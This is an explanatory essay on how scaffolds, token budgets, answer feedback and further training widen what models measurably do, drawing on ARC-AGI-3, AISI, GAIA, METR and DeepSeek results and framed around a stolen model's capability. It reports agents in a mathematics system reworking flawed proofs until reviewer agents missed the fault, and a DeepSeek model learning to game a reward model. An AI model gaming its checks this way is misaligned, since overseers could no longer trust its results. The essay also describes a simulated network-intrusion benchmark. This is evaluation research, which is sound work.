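ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's newest model on unpublished games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

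The first, the Standard harness, is minimal and treats every company's models alike. The model decides which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations by replacing them with shorter versions, so that the model can build on earlier work.

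ARC Prize reported the best result from each harness, and these came from different reasoning-effort settings. With the Standard harness, the model scored 62.7% at the highest setting and 17.5% at the "low" setting. With the other harness, it scored 98.6% and 98.0%, so effort made almost no difference. A tester with only the Standard harness would have concluded that performance depended heavily on reasoning effort.

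The better result also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. In games that the model solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. The elicitation gap here did not come from the size of the budget, so a service that tried to close it by spending more on the Standard harness would have wasted its money.

OpenAI had reported a smaller version of the effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff, puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%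 to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores and sells access to the settings it recommends. ARC Prize's later test of GPT-6 Astra is better evidence because ARC Prize runs the benchmark and used unpublished games.

A thief who ran the model on its own machines would have access to all the model's reasoning and could keep it without OpenAI's help, but would first have to realise that keeping it mattered. A developer knows how it trained its model to work through a long task, and the weight file doesn't include that information.

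ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models from different companies, and for that purpose Astra's 62.7% is the right number. A government that wants to know what a rival can do should care more about the 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored on the Standard harness, when the like-for-like figure for Astra was 62.7%. An intelligence service could make the same error by testing its own country's model with a good scaffold and the rival's with a basic one.

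### A mathematics system built around a model

Much larger scaffolds can draw on days of work. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google system in which many AI agents divide up a mathematical problem, search the literature, write and test programs, and review one another's arguments. Most of the agents use Gemini 3.1 Pro. In May 2026 Google reported that the system solved 23 of the 48 research-level mathematics problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, or 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 19%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, entered the problems itself, and Google's developers did not see them.

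The two scores came from very different test conditions. Epoch's usual test gives a model a Python interpreter and a strict limit on tokens. The Google system had 48 hours per problem, its own tools and no limit on tokens, and it probably cost considerably more to run. It could also call Gemini Deep Think, a separate Google reasoning system, when it needed a proof. A thief with only the weights of Gemini 3.1 Pro would therefore have lacked part of what produced the 48%. That score also has a margin of error of about 14 points either way because the test had so few problems.

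Examples from a separate internal test help show where the extra performance came from. On a problem about tilings, the system converted the question into a large logic puzzle and, after repeated programming and testing, solved it with a public software library. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone tried to reason its way to the answer, which is much harder. On another problem, the system looked up the exact statement of a theorem that the model alone had only approximated. Competent outsiders could copy both methods.

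The scaffold had drawbacks too. An agent that could not repair a faulty argument occasionally reworked it until the reviewing agents no longer noticed the fault, and some reviews kept repeating without reaching a conclusion. On FrontierMath, the system solved three problems that no earlier system had solved but failed on two that other systems had solved, so the best procedure for a whole benchmark may not be the best for every task in it.

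The table gives the main comparisons. Its last column matters most for interpreting the gaps, because a gap is due entirely to elicitation only if the weights are identical and the tasks and grading also stayed the same.

| Model and test | Lower score | Higher score | Main change | Time between results | Identical weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow | 0.05 | 1.00 | Reasoning, tools, more attempts | Two months | Very probably |
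| GPT-4, SWE-bench Lite | 2.7% | 28.3% | Several agents in place of simple search | Less than a year | Uncertain |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 33% | 62.2% | More effort and prompts suited to the benchmark | Months; higher score first | Uncertain |
| GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | 26 of 85 | 79 of 85 | Fuller history, more tools, planning, five attempts | Weeks | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 99.9% | Reasoning kept between actions | Same day | Yes |
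| Gemini 3.1 Pro, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 19% | 48% | Many agents, no token limit | Both by May 2026 | Not entirely |

### How far the cases generalise

Averaging these gaps and applying the result to a newly stolen model would be a mistake, because published results favor large gains. Researchers who spend a month on a scaffold and gain one point have little to publish, and nobody knows how often this has happened. A few failures appear in papers that also report a success. Turtayev and colleagues, for example, tried a method that explores several lines of attack in parallel, and it did no better than their simpler scaffold. Public rankings add to the bias because the top entry is the best of many. When Starace fixed the models, tasks and scaffolds in advance, the largest difference within one model was 28 points, and most were much smaller.

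Several of the first tests were also poor. Meta's prompt ruled out written reasoning two years after researchers had shown its value. The original InterCode scaffold hid most of the output of the model's own commands. A well-funded intelligence service would avoid many of these errors, so its concern should be the gap between a good test and the best one. The closest example here is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 49% in Anthropic's simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. But ARC Prize, despite its expertise, used a scaffold in which OpenAI's models did badly. It had chosen a generic scaffold for fairness, and a service might do the same to compare models from several countries.

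Memorisation may also have raised some of these scores. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that large models had probably seen some of the SWE-bench tasks in training. Epoch AI considers the benchmark's contamination risk high, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the rating "Flawed". Turtayev and colleagues checked for leaks by asking their agent to submit flags without solving the puzzles. It got nine right. Some were easy to guess, but in other runs the agent submitted flags belonging to different puzzles, so it had probably memorised at least part of the set.

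Memorised answers affect these comparisons less than the scores themselves, because the same weights contain the same memorised answers under every scaffold. Even if all nine of those puzzles were among the 53 that GPT-4o gained, removing them would leave a gain of 44. But a scaffold can help a model recall an answer by letting it open the file where the bug is or try several half-remembered flags, so the tests on new or unpublished problems are more convincing. Meta generated its programs artificially to avoid memorisation, and ARC Prize and Epoch keep their problems private.

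Scaffold developers can also overfit to a benchmark. They see the public tasks, learn which mistakes lose points and write prompts that prevent them. A scaffold that gained 29 points on SWE-bench Verified in this way might gain much less on a private company's code. A rival's engineers would do the same tuning for the tasks their government cared about, and could have years to do it.

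## Controlled experiments on unchanged weights

Controlled experiments are a better guide to the typical elicitation gap than published record scores, because experimenters choose the models, tasks and methods in advance and report small effects as well as large ones.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a large experiment of this kind on inference compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave up to 12 models much larger token budgets than testers usually allow.

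The main part of the study covered six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, dating from May 2025 to March 2026. They were tested on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. TerminalBench tests tasks done by typing commands into a computer, and SWE-Bench Pro tests repairs to real software. FrontierMath contains advanced mathematical problems, HealthBench tests medical advice, and Humanity's Last Exam contains academic questions. McFadyen and colleagues added AISI's existing results from two hacking tests. Only two of the 12 models took all seven tests.

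All the models used the same simple ReAct scaffold, in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. They could run commands and Python programs on TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, but had no tools for the other two benchmarks. Three features let them work for much longer than usual. They had 5 to 30 million tokens for each attempt, depending on the benchmark. When an attempt's history grew too long, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. A model could also submit up to 999 answers, although a separate model ended the attempt if it judged three in a row to be the same. Each model made ten attempts at every task, five of them with feedback on whether its answers were right.

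### Reading a success curve

A single score shows how a model did with one budget. McFadyen and colleagues instead plotted a cumulative success curve, which shows the score at every budget up to the maximum. For attempt i, let s<sub>i</sub> be the best score the attempt ever reached, and κ<sub>i</sub> the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached it. The attempt's own curve is

S<sub>i</sub>(t) = s<sub>i</sub> if κ<sub>i</sub> ≤ t, and 0 otherwise,

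and the published curve is the average of S<sub>i</sub>(t) over all the attempts.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at one mathematical problem. Three succeed, after 400,000, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and the other two never do. The curve of success rate against token budget is zero below 400,000 tokens, then rises to 20% at 400,000, 40% at 3 million and 60% at 8 million. A tester who stopped every attempt at 1 million tokens would report 20%, while one who stopped at 10 million would report 60%. Each point on the curve is a lower bound on C(w,T,B) at that budget.

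The curve can never fall, because an attempt keeps its credit for a right answer even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. A user who takes the model's last answer may therefore do worse than the curve suggests. McFadyen and colleagues checked this on the attempts without feedback by counting only the first or only the last submission. Success rates dropped on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They dropped most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

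### Where more tokens helped

For each benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues worked out the budget that published tests usually allow and measured how far the curve rose between that point and their own maximum. The table gives the average gain and, after the ± sign, the spread across the six models. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget | Gain in percentage points | Gain per tenfold increase |
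|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | About 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | About 6 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | About 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | About 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | About 0.1 |

The average gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are large, but some models gained far more than others. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain. The sample had only 12 problems, each worth about eight points, so the average gain amounts to between one and two extra problems. The problems were public, and some of the newer models may have seen them in training.

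The HealthBench results are good evidence that the gap can be negligible. A token budget 625 times the usual one added a third of a point, and all six models had stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. One possible reason is that the answers depend on whether a model knows the relevant medicine, which more time won't change. McFadyen and colleagues also allow that the scaffold or the automatic grader may have lowered the scores.

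TerminalBench looks similar in the fourth column but not in the last. Its gain was small mainly because the study's budget was only about a third larger than the largest published one. Relative to the increase in budget, TerminalBench scores were rising almost as fast as FrontierMath scores. Budgets in published tests of TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro also vary widely, and the smallest are equivalent to under a million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success rates on these two benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. A service that copied a published test with a small budget could therefore have missed much of a model's capability.

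An organization with a rival's weights would often struggle to find out what token limit a published test had used. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 reports, leaderboards and announcements that gave results or test conditions for their seven benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

### Hacking tasks at 50 and 100 million tokens

The two hacking tests used even larger budgets. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, like those in InterCode-CTF, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models tested on it were still improving when they reached the limit.

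McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the full budget with the score at half of it, and counted a curve as flat if it was rising by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in budget. That is about 0.3 points over the last doubling, a standard strict enough that a curve rising only slowly can fail it. But the puzzle results don't depend on that distinction alone, since The Decoder reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, and that some tasks took 50 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on work with the security company Irregular, also concludes that testers need large budgets to understand what recent models can do.

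The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The model has to get into the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and copy data from a protected database. Folkerts and colleagues described the test in an earlier study by AISI and Irregular, and McFadyen and colleagues reused AISI's results for five models with up to 100 million tokens. Three of the five were still improving at that limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had stopped improving. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have got stuck early in the attack, while Mythos Preview completed most of the steps on average and probably stopped improving because it had less left to gain. These results come from one simulated network and five attempts per model.

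AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete the attack, and no model it tested completed it on fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI points out that the longest tasks are the first to exhaust a fixed token budget. A tester with a 10-million-token limit would have seen models solve many short puzzles but never finish the network attack, and might have concluded that they couldn't carry out long operations. The larger budget is cheap for a government. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for an attempt at the network.

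### Newer models and larger budgets

Later models reached higher scores at the largest budgets on most of the benchmarks. To find out why, McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement into three parts: whether a model could solve a task in at least two separate attempts, how consistently it solved those tasks, and how many tokens it needed. Their analysis covered six benchmarks and left out the network attack because it is a single task. Later models solved more tasks on all six and were more consistent on all but HealthBench, but they used fewer tokens on only four.

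Later models also gained more from each increase in budget on the hacking puzzles, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally kept improving. A service that tested every generation with the same small budget would therefore underestimate recent progress most in hacking, mathematics and command-line work. The token budgets that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, sets for foreign models matter for the same reason.

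Splitting a budget among ten separate attempts helped later models less than earlier ones on all five main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. Repeated submissions also tended to help later models less on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, because those models were right more often the first time. Each trend rests on six models and could be due to chance. If the trends hold, testers who give a recent model one long attempt lose less by leaving out restarts than they would have a year earlier.

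### Attempts with and without an answer key

In half of the attempts, the scaffold returned only a confirmation that it had saved the model's answer. In the other half, it returned whether the answer was correct, or on HealthBench its score in points, and ended the attempt at the first fully correct answer. McFadyen and colleagues pooled the two conditions in their headline figures.

The difference was largest on Humanity's Last Exam, where the gain beyond the usual budget was 15.5 ± 12.3 points with feedback and 8.3 ± 7.5 without it. On FrontierMath, the gains were almost equal, at 11.9 ± 10.1 points with feedback and 11.4 ± 12.8 without it, and on the two software benchmarks feedback made almost no difference to the gain. A likely explanation is that a model with tools can test much of its own work by running it. The models had no tools on Humanity's Last Exam, so feedback was their only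 signal to keep looking.

McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback most realistic for tasks that supply their own check, as hacking and programming usually do, so it was appropriate to include it in the hacking tests. Someone who asks for expert advice on an unfamiliar subject has no answer key, so the condition without feedback is closer to their situation. Even the scores without feedback are somewhat too high for such a person, because the curve gives credit if any submitted answer is right, and the person has to pick one.

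An intelligence service that has the answers to its own test questions can easily make the mistake of letting a stolen model retry each question until it answers correctly. The resulting score will be realistic for hacking but too high for expert advice.

### Five models in three scaffolds

McFadyen and colleagues varied the budget within one scaffold, while Starace compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark that tests whether a general assistant can answer questions by searching the web, reading files and calculating. Starace published the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, which made it harder to select a favourable result afterwards. Five models each had three attempts at 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2).

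The first scaffold was a standard ReAct loop. In the second, the model took turns as a planner that proposed steps, an actor that carried them out, and a rater that accepted the result or sent it back. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then started over with that plan provided. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at Level 2.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
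|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 (83.7) | 65.5 (82.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 (74.4) | 59.7 (71.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 (50.7) | 22.5 (24.5) |

The figures in brackets exclude attempts ended by a software fault. Anthropic's web tool sometimes returned an error code that the company's own software library could not read, which ended 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two scaffolds with planners. Starace's main analysis counts those attempts as wrong, which gives a 14-point gap between Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds at Level 2. Excluding them widens the gap to 28 points.

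As far as the fault is concerned, 14 points is the minimum gap, because the fault ended 43 attempts in Opus's best scaffold and some of them would surely have succeeded. The 28-point figure is correct only if those attempts would have succeeded as often as the rest. That is doubtful, because the fault tended to occur once an attempt was long enough for the scaffold to remove older material, and long attempts probably belonged to harder questions. The true gap is likely between the two figures.

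Unequal tools are a more serious weakness. The ReAct scaffold had a web browser, while the two scaffolds with planners had the same search tool and text editor, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the planning. Opus's Level 2 scores with the two planning scaffolds differed by only four points in the main analysis and one point without the faulty attempts, and neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero. A service with the wrong scaffold would still have underestimated Opus by at least 14 points, but it might have closed the gap by changing only the tools.

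Comparing only those two scaffolds also weakens one of Starace's conclusions. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but rejected the prediction because Opus had the largest gap at Level 2. With equal tools, Haiku, the weakest of the five models, had the largest gap. It scored 20 points lower at Level 2 when it had to follow its own complete plan than when a rater could send its work back. Gemini scored 11 points higher with the plan, and the other three models' scores differed by four points or less. The same scaffold was therefore the best for Gemini and the worst for Haiku, so a service that perfected a scaffold on its own country's model could not assume it would suit a rival's.

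The ReAct scaffold scored lower even though it made more tool calls. Averaged over the models at Level 2, it made 22 calls per attempt, against about six for the scaffold that planned first. Gemini's 86% with the planning scaffold also had the lowest cost per correct answer at Level 2, at 23 cents.

Starace worked alone, and nobody else has repeated the experiment. Only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned attempts finished. GAIA's answers for these questions are public, so the models may have memorised some of them. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, contrary to the published plan. A scaffold that makes a model plan may partly replace that reasoning, so the gaps might be smaller with it switched on.

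Most of the gaps were modest. In the main analysis, GPT-5.5's scores varied by four points across the three scaffolds at Level 1 and six at Level 2, and Gemini's varied by six at Level 1. A service that tested GPT-5.5 on GAIA with any of the three scaffolds would have obtained a score reasonably close to the best one.

### Scores shift more than rankings

A government may care less about a rival model's exact score than about whether that model is ahead of the government's own. Rankings seem more stable than scores. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) examined whether testers could save money by running only some of a benchmark's tasks, using results from eight benchmarks that covered 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations. In one test, Ndzomga set aside all the systems that used a particular scaffold and chose a smaller set of tasks based on the other systems'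 results. Ndzomga then predicted the set-aside systems' scores and rankings on the whole benchmark from their results on those tasks.

The predicted rankings were close to the actual ones, with a correlation of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect match) and about 90% of pairs in the right order. Scores were harder to predict. The predictions accounted for 65% of the variation in scores when the scaffold was new, compared with 90% when the data could include other systems with the same scaffold. On one web-browsing benchmark, the score predictions were less accurate than using the average score for every system, but the predicted ranking was still close to the actual one.

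This is weaker support for stable rankings than it may appear. Ndzomga ranked systems, each a model with a scaffold, and predicted each system's place from its own results on the smaller set of tasks. The study did not test whether a model would keep its place with a different scaffold, and seven of the eight benchmarks had only two scaffolds.

In Starace's main analysis at Level 2, the five models rank in the same order in all three scaffolds, except that Gemini overtakes GPT-5.5 when it plans first. Without the faulty attempts, Opus ranks third with ReAct and first with the planner, actor and rater. Sonnet is fourth and Haiku last in every case.

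*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports less stability on a small set of customer-service tasks. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 26.7 points. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold, tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another, and came last in ReAct. But a single task was worth nearly seven points, and chance could move a score by about 13 points, so some of these changes in rank may be noise.

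These results suggest that a service can trust one model's wide lead over another even if its scaffold is mediocre, as long as it tests both models in the same one. It can't reliably rank two closely matched models this way. A stable ranking also doesn't help much in judging whether a model has crossed an agreed capability threshold, because that depends on the model's actual score.

### What a flat curve rules out

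When a success curve stops rising, it shows that more tokens, spent in the same way, would add little, but the model may still be capable of more. On SWE-Bench Pro, the curves had nearly levelled off by 30 million tokens, yet 92% of the attempts without feedback ended because the model kept submitting the same repair, and only 8% used up the budget. A larger budget could not have helped the 92%, but a scaffold that made the model try a different approach might have, if the model could find a better one.

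On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4 without feedback stopped improving before it reached 5 million tokens. With feedback, it was still improving at that point, although the weights, questions and budget were the same. Dividing the 5 million tokens among ten separate attempts made an even larger difference. Averaged over the six models, the share of questions with at least one right answer was 41.7% for one long attempt and 60.6% for ten short ones. A rival could use the extra right answers only if it could tell which answers were right.

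Even on HealthBench, which had the flattest curves, the share of tasks on which a model reached a good score rose from 50% with one attempt to 78% with ten. Grading errors may explain some of this increase, because a small language model graded the answers and its scores were often well off. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because the grader overrated answers about as often as it underrated them. They would cancel in an average, but the best-scoring of ten attempts is often one that the grader overrated. The grading on Humanity's Last Exam was much more reliable. In a check against two stronger models, the grader had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

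McFadyen and colleagues think extra computation helps most when the model can use it productively, for example to search, run programs, check its work or try another approach. This fits their results on hacking and mathematics, where the gap is likely to be large for a service with a small budget. The gap was negligible when the usual budget was already large, as on SWE-Bench Pro, or when extra computation did not help, as on HealthBench. These findings don't cover scaffolds they did not try, and they describe their methods as deliberately simple and their results as a lower bound.

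A flat curve is stronger evidence of a limit if it stays flat across several scaffolds, with and without feedback, and with the budget divided in different ways. A service that found this could fairly tell its government that a rival using similar methods would probably get no further with the same weights. But these tests cover only the unchanged weights. A rival could also train the model further, an option that METR compared with better scaffolding in 2024.

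## Further training of weights already in hand

In March 2024, METR compared how much GPT-4 gained from further training and from better scaffolds. Its test had 195 tasks in 12 groups, including small programming jobs, repairs to faulty servers, two hacking exercises and many hard questions. The model could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and its scores had stopped rising by that point.

METR first ran several versions of GPT-4 in the same simple scaffold. The base model completed 5% of the tasks, while the June 2023 release, which had been through OpenAI's post-training, completed 30%. METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold by switching to OpenAI's format for tool calls and adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the final scaffold, GPT-4 proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked one.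 The score rose to 38%, but each figure had a margin of error of about six points, so the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

OpenAI's post-training thus raised the score about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold. METR concluded that testers should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as an agent before judging it. More tentatively, it concluded that outsiders will struggle to improve a model dramatically once its developer has done this well, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

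Some of METR's choices may have exaggerated the gains. Its staff spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt, so that model's 5% score is probably too low. They also kept some groups of tasks only if a similar agent had succeeded at least once, which favours tasks that separate agents of about that level. Other limits had the opposite effect. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which accepted examples but did not offer reinforcement learning, whereas a thief with the weights could have used any method. Dangerous tasks may also be less like what OpenAI had trained for, which would leave more room for improvement.

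### How examples and rewards change the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, a trainer gives the model an example, such as a bug report followed by a good repair, and adjusts the weights so that each token of the repair becomes slightly more probable. The trainer repeats this with thousands or millions of examples. This can take very little computing. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 1.5 million examples to turn DeepSeek-V3's base model into a chat model. All the post-training took 5,000 GPU hours (a GPU hour is one specialised chip running for one hour), compared with 2.66 million for the first training run. Getting good examples is harder, since they have to come from people or from another capable model.

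Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs only questions and a way to check the answers. In the method DeepSeek uses, called group relative policy optimization, the model writes 16 answers to the same question. A program gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then calculates each answer's advantage over the rest of its group:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

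If four of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Without showing the model how to solve the problem, the trainer adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, with limits that keep each adjustment small.

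Reinforcement learning that compares 16 answers to each question teaches the model nothing when all 16 are wrong, because they all get the same reward. A model with a 3% chance of success per attempt will get at least one of the 16 right about 39% of the time. With a 0.01% chance, it will do so about once in 600 groups of 16. The training therefore has to start with tasks the model can already do occasionally, although progress on easier questions may bring harder ones within reach later. A hundred straight failures don't rule out a success rate as high as 3%, so an intelligence service might conclude that a model can't do a task that reinforcement learning could soon make routine.

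The need to check answers also limits which subjects the method suits. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because they were too hard to grade automatically. When it rewarded answers using a second model's helpfulness scores, the rewards kept rising while results on programming contests got worse. The trained model had learned to produce answers that the second model scored too highly.

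### DeepSeek-V3 and the models made from it

DeepSeek published the weights of V3 in late December 2024, a day before it published any documentation, as Willison noted at the time in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*. For that day, anyone who had downloaded the weights was in much the same position as someone who had stolen them.

A tester with the base weights could have tried the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 difficult problems for high-school students. The base model solved 15.6% of them on average when DeepSeek prompted it to reason before answering, according to the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025). DeepSeek's chat version of V3 solved 39.2%.

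In January 2025 DeepSeek released two more models built from the same base. R1-Zero's only post-training was reinforcement learning on checkable questions, and it solved 77.9% of the AIME problems. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised its score to 86.7%. R1, which had a longer course of training, solved 79.8% with single answers.

The table compares the chat version of V3 with the two later models. All scores are percentages.

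| Benchmark | What it tests | V3 chat | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | Mathematics | 43.2 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 36.2 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code | 49.6 | 12.2 | 53.3 |
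| IF-Eval | Following instructions on format | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of facts | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 |

Memorisation is unlikely to explain the gains in mathematics. V3's training data runs to July 2024, so the base model may have seen the AIME problems, which are older. But CNMO 2024, a Chinese olympiad, took place after that date, and R1-Zero scored more than twice as high on it as the chat model.

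The gains were much smaller on software repair. DeepSeek attributed this to a shortage of suitable training tasks and expected later versions to improve. R1-Zero was also much worse than the chat model at following instructions and editing code, and it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A service that had repeated DeepSeek's experiment but tested only code editing would have thought the training had failed.

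To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning. It then alternated between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. The second round of fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples, most of them the model's own correct solutions. Only the last stage included rewards for answers that people would prefer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that these rewards were workable only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

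Part of the improvement came from longer answers, so it depended on inference compute as well as training. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training without anyone instructing it to write more. Its scores and answer length both jumped after 8,200 steps, when DeepSeek doubled the limit on answer length from about 33,000 tokens to 66,000. In the V3 report, DeepSeek had limited every model to about 8,000 tokens per answer. A tester who kept that limit for R1 would probably have cut off many answers before the model finished reasoning.

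### The price of the added training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a fuller edition of the same paper, gives the cost of each stage at a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, or $202,000, running on 512 chips for just over eight days. R1 cost another $82,000, and its training examples cost $10,000. The total of $294,000 is about 5% of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reports for V3.

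In the earlier notation, let w be the V3 base model and T be AIME. C(w,T,B) was at least 77.9% for a computing budget B of about $200,000, but a tester who spent a few dollars on prompts would have measured 15.6%.

Anyone who had to work out the method would have paid more. The V3 figure excludes earlier research and trial runs, and DeepSeek also experimented on a smaller model to prepare for R1. An outside team would have needed a large set of questions with reliable answers, software for reinforcement learning on a model with 671 billion weights, and staff who could make it work. A major intelligence service could have acquired all of these, but might not have thought it worth the effort. DeepSeek disclosed R1's training cost only in September 2025, eight months after the model's release, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

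The V3 report did contain clues, since it described the reinforcement learning method in full and disclosed that an internal R1 model had produced some of the examples used to train the chat version. DeepSeek therefore already had a reasoning model when outsiders first downloaded V3. The chat model's 39.2% also partly reflected R1's contribution, so it did not measure what ordinary post-training would have achieved.

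METR's tentative conclusion that competent post-training leaves little to gain fits the software repair result better than the AIME result. V3's chat version was competently trained and matched leading American chat models on many tests, yet further training of the same base model produced twice its AIME score. On software repair, which is closer to METR's agent tasks, the same training added only seven points.

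### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

Training on rewards alone taught R1-Zero to solve four or five times as many AIME problems as its base model. Guo and colleagues conclude that base models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that developers can bring it out with hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power.

*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, makes a general case for this view. It compares a base model to a Formula 1 car whose chassis and engine are fixed at the start of the season, but which gets much faster through changes to everything else. The developers of OLMoE, a small open model, raised its average score on their post-training tests from 35 to 48 without redoing most of the original training. The essay also notes that reinforcement learning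 on a few thousand mathematical questions can achieve more than supervised training on millions of worked solutions. A few thousand questions would hardly be enough if the training had to teach mathematics from scratch.

Yue and colleagues (2025) tested the idea directly in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the hundreds.

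A hypothetical case with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and the other in 2%. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, because the model now always tries the approach that worked on the first problem. With one attempt at each, the trained model solves 45% of the problems on average and the base model 6%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce. By contrast, training on examples from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

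Wen and colleagues (2025) replied that some of the base models' successes were lucky. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. When they counted an answer only if the reasoning was also sound, the trained models kept their advantage even with many attempts. This objection is serious for mathematics but weaker for programming, where a wrong program rarely passes a thorough set of tests.

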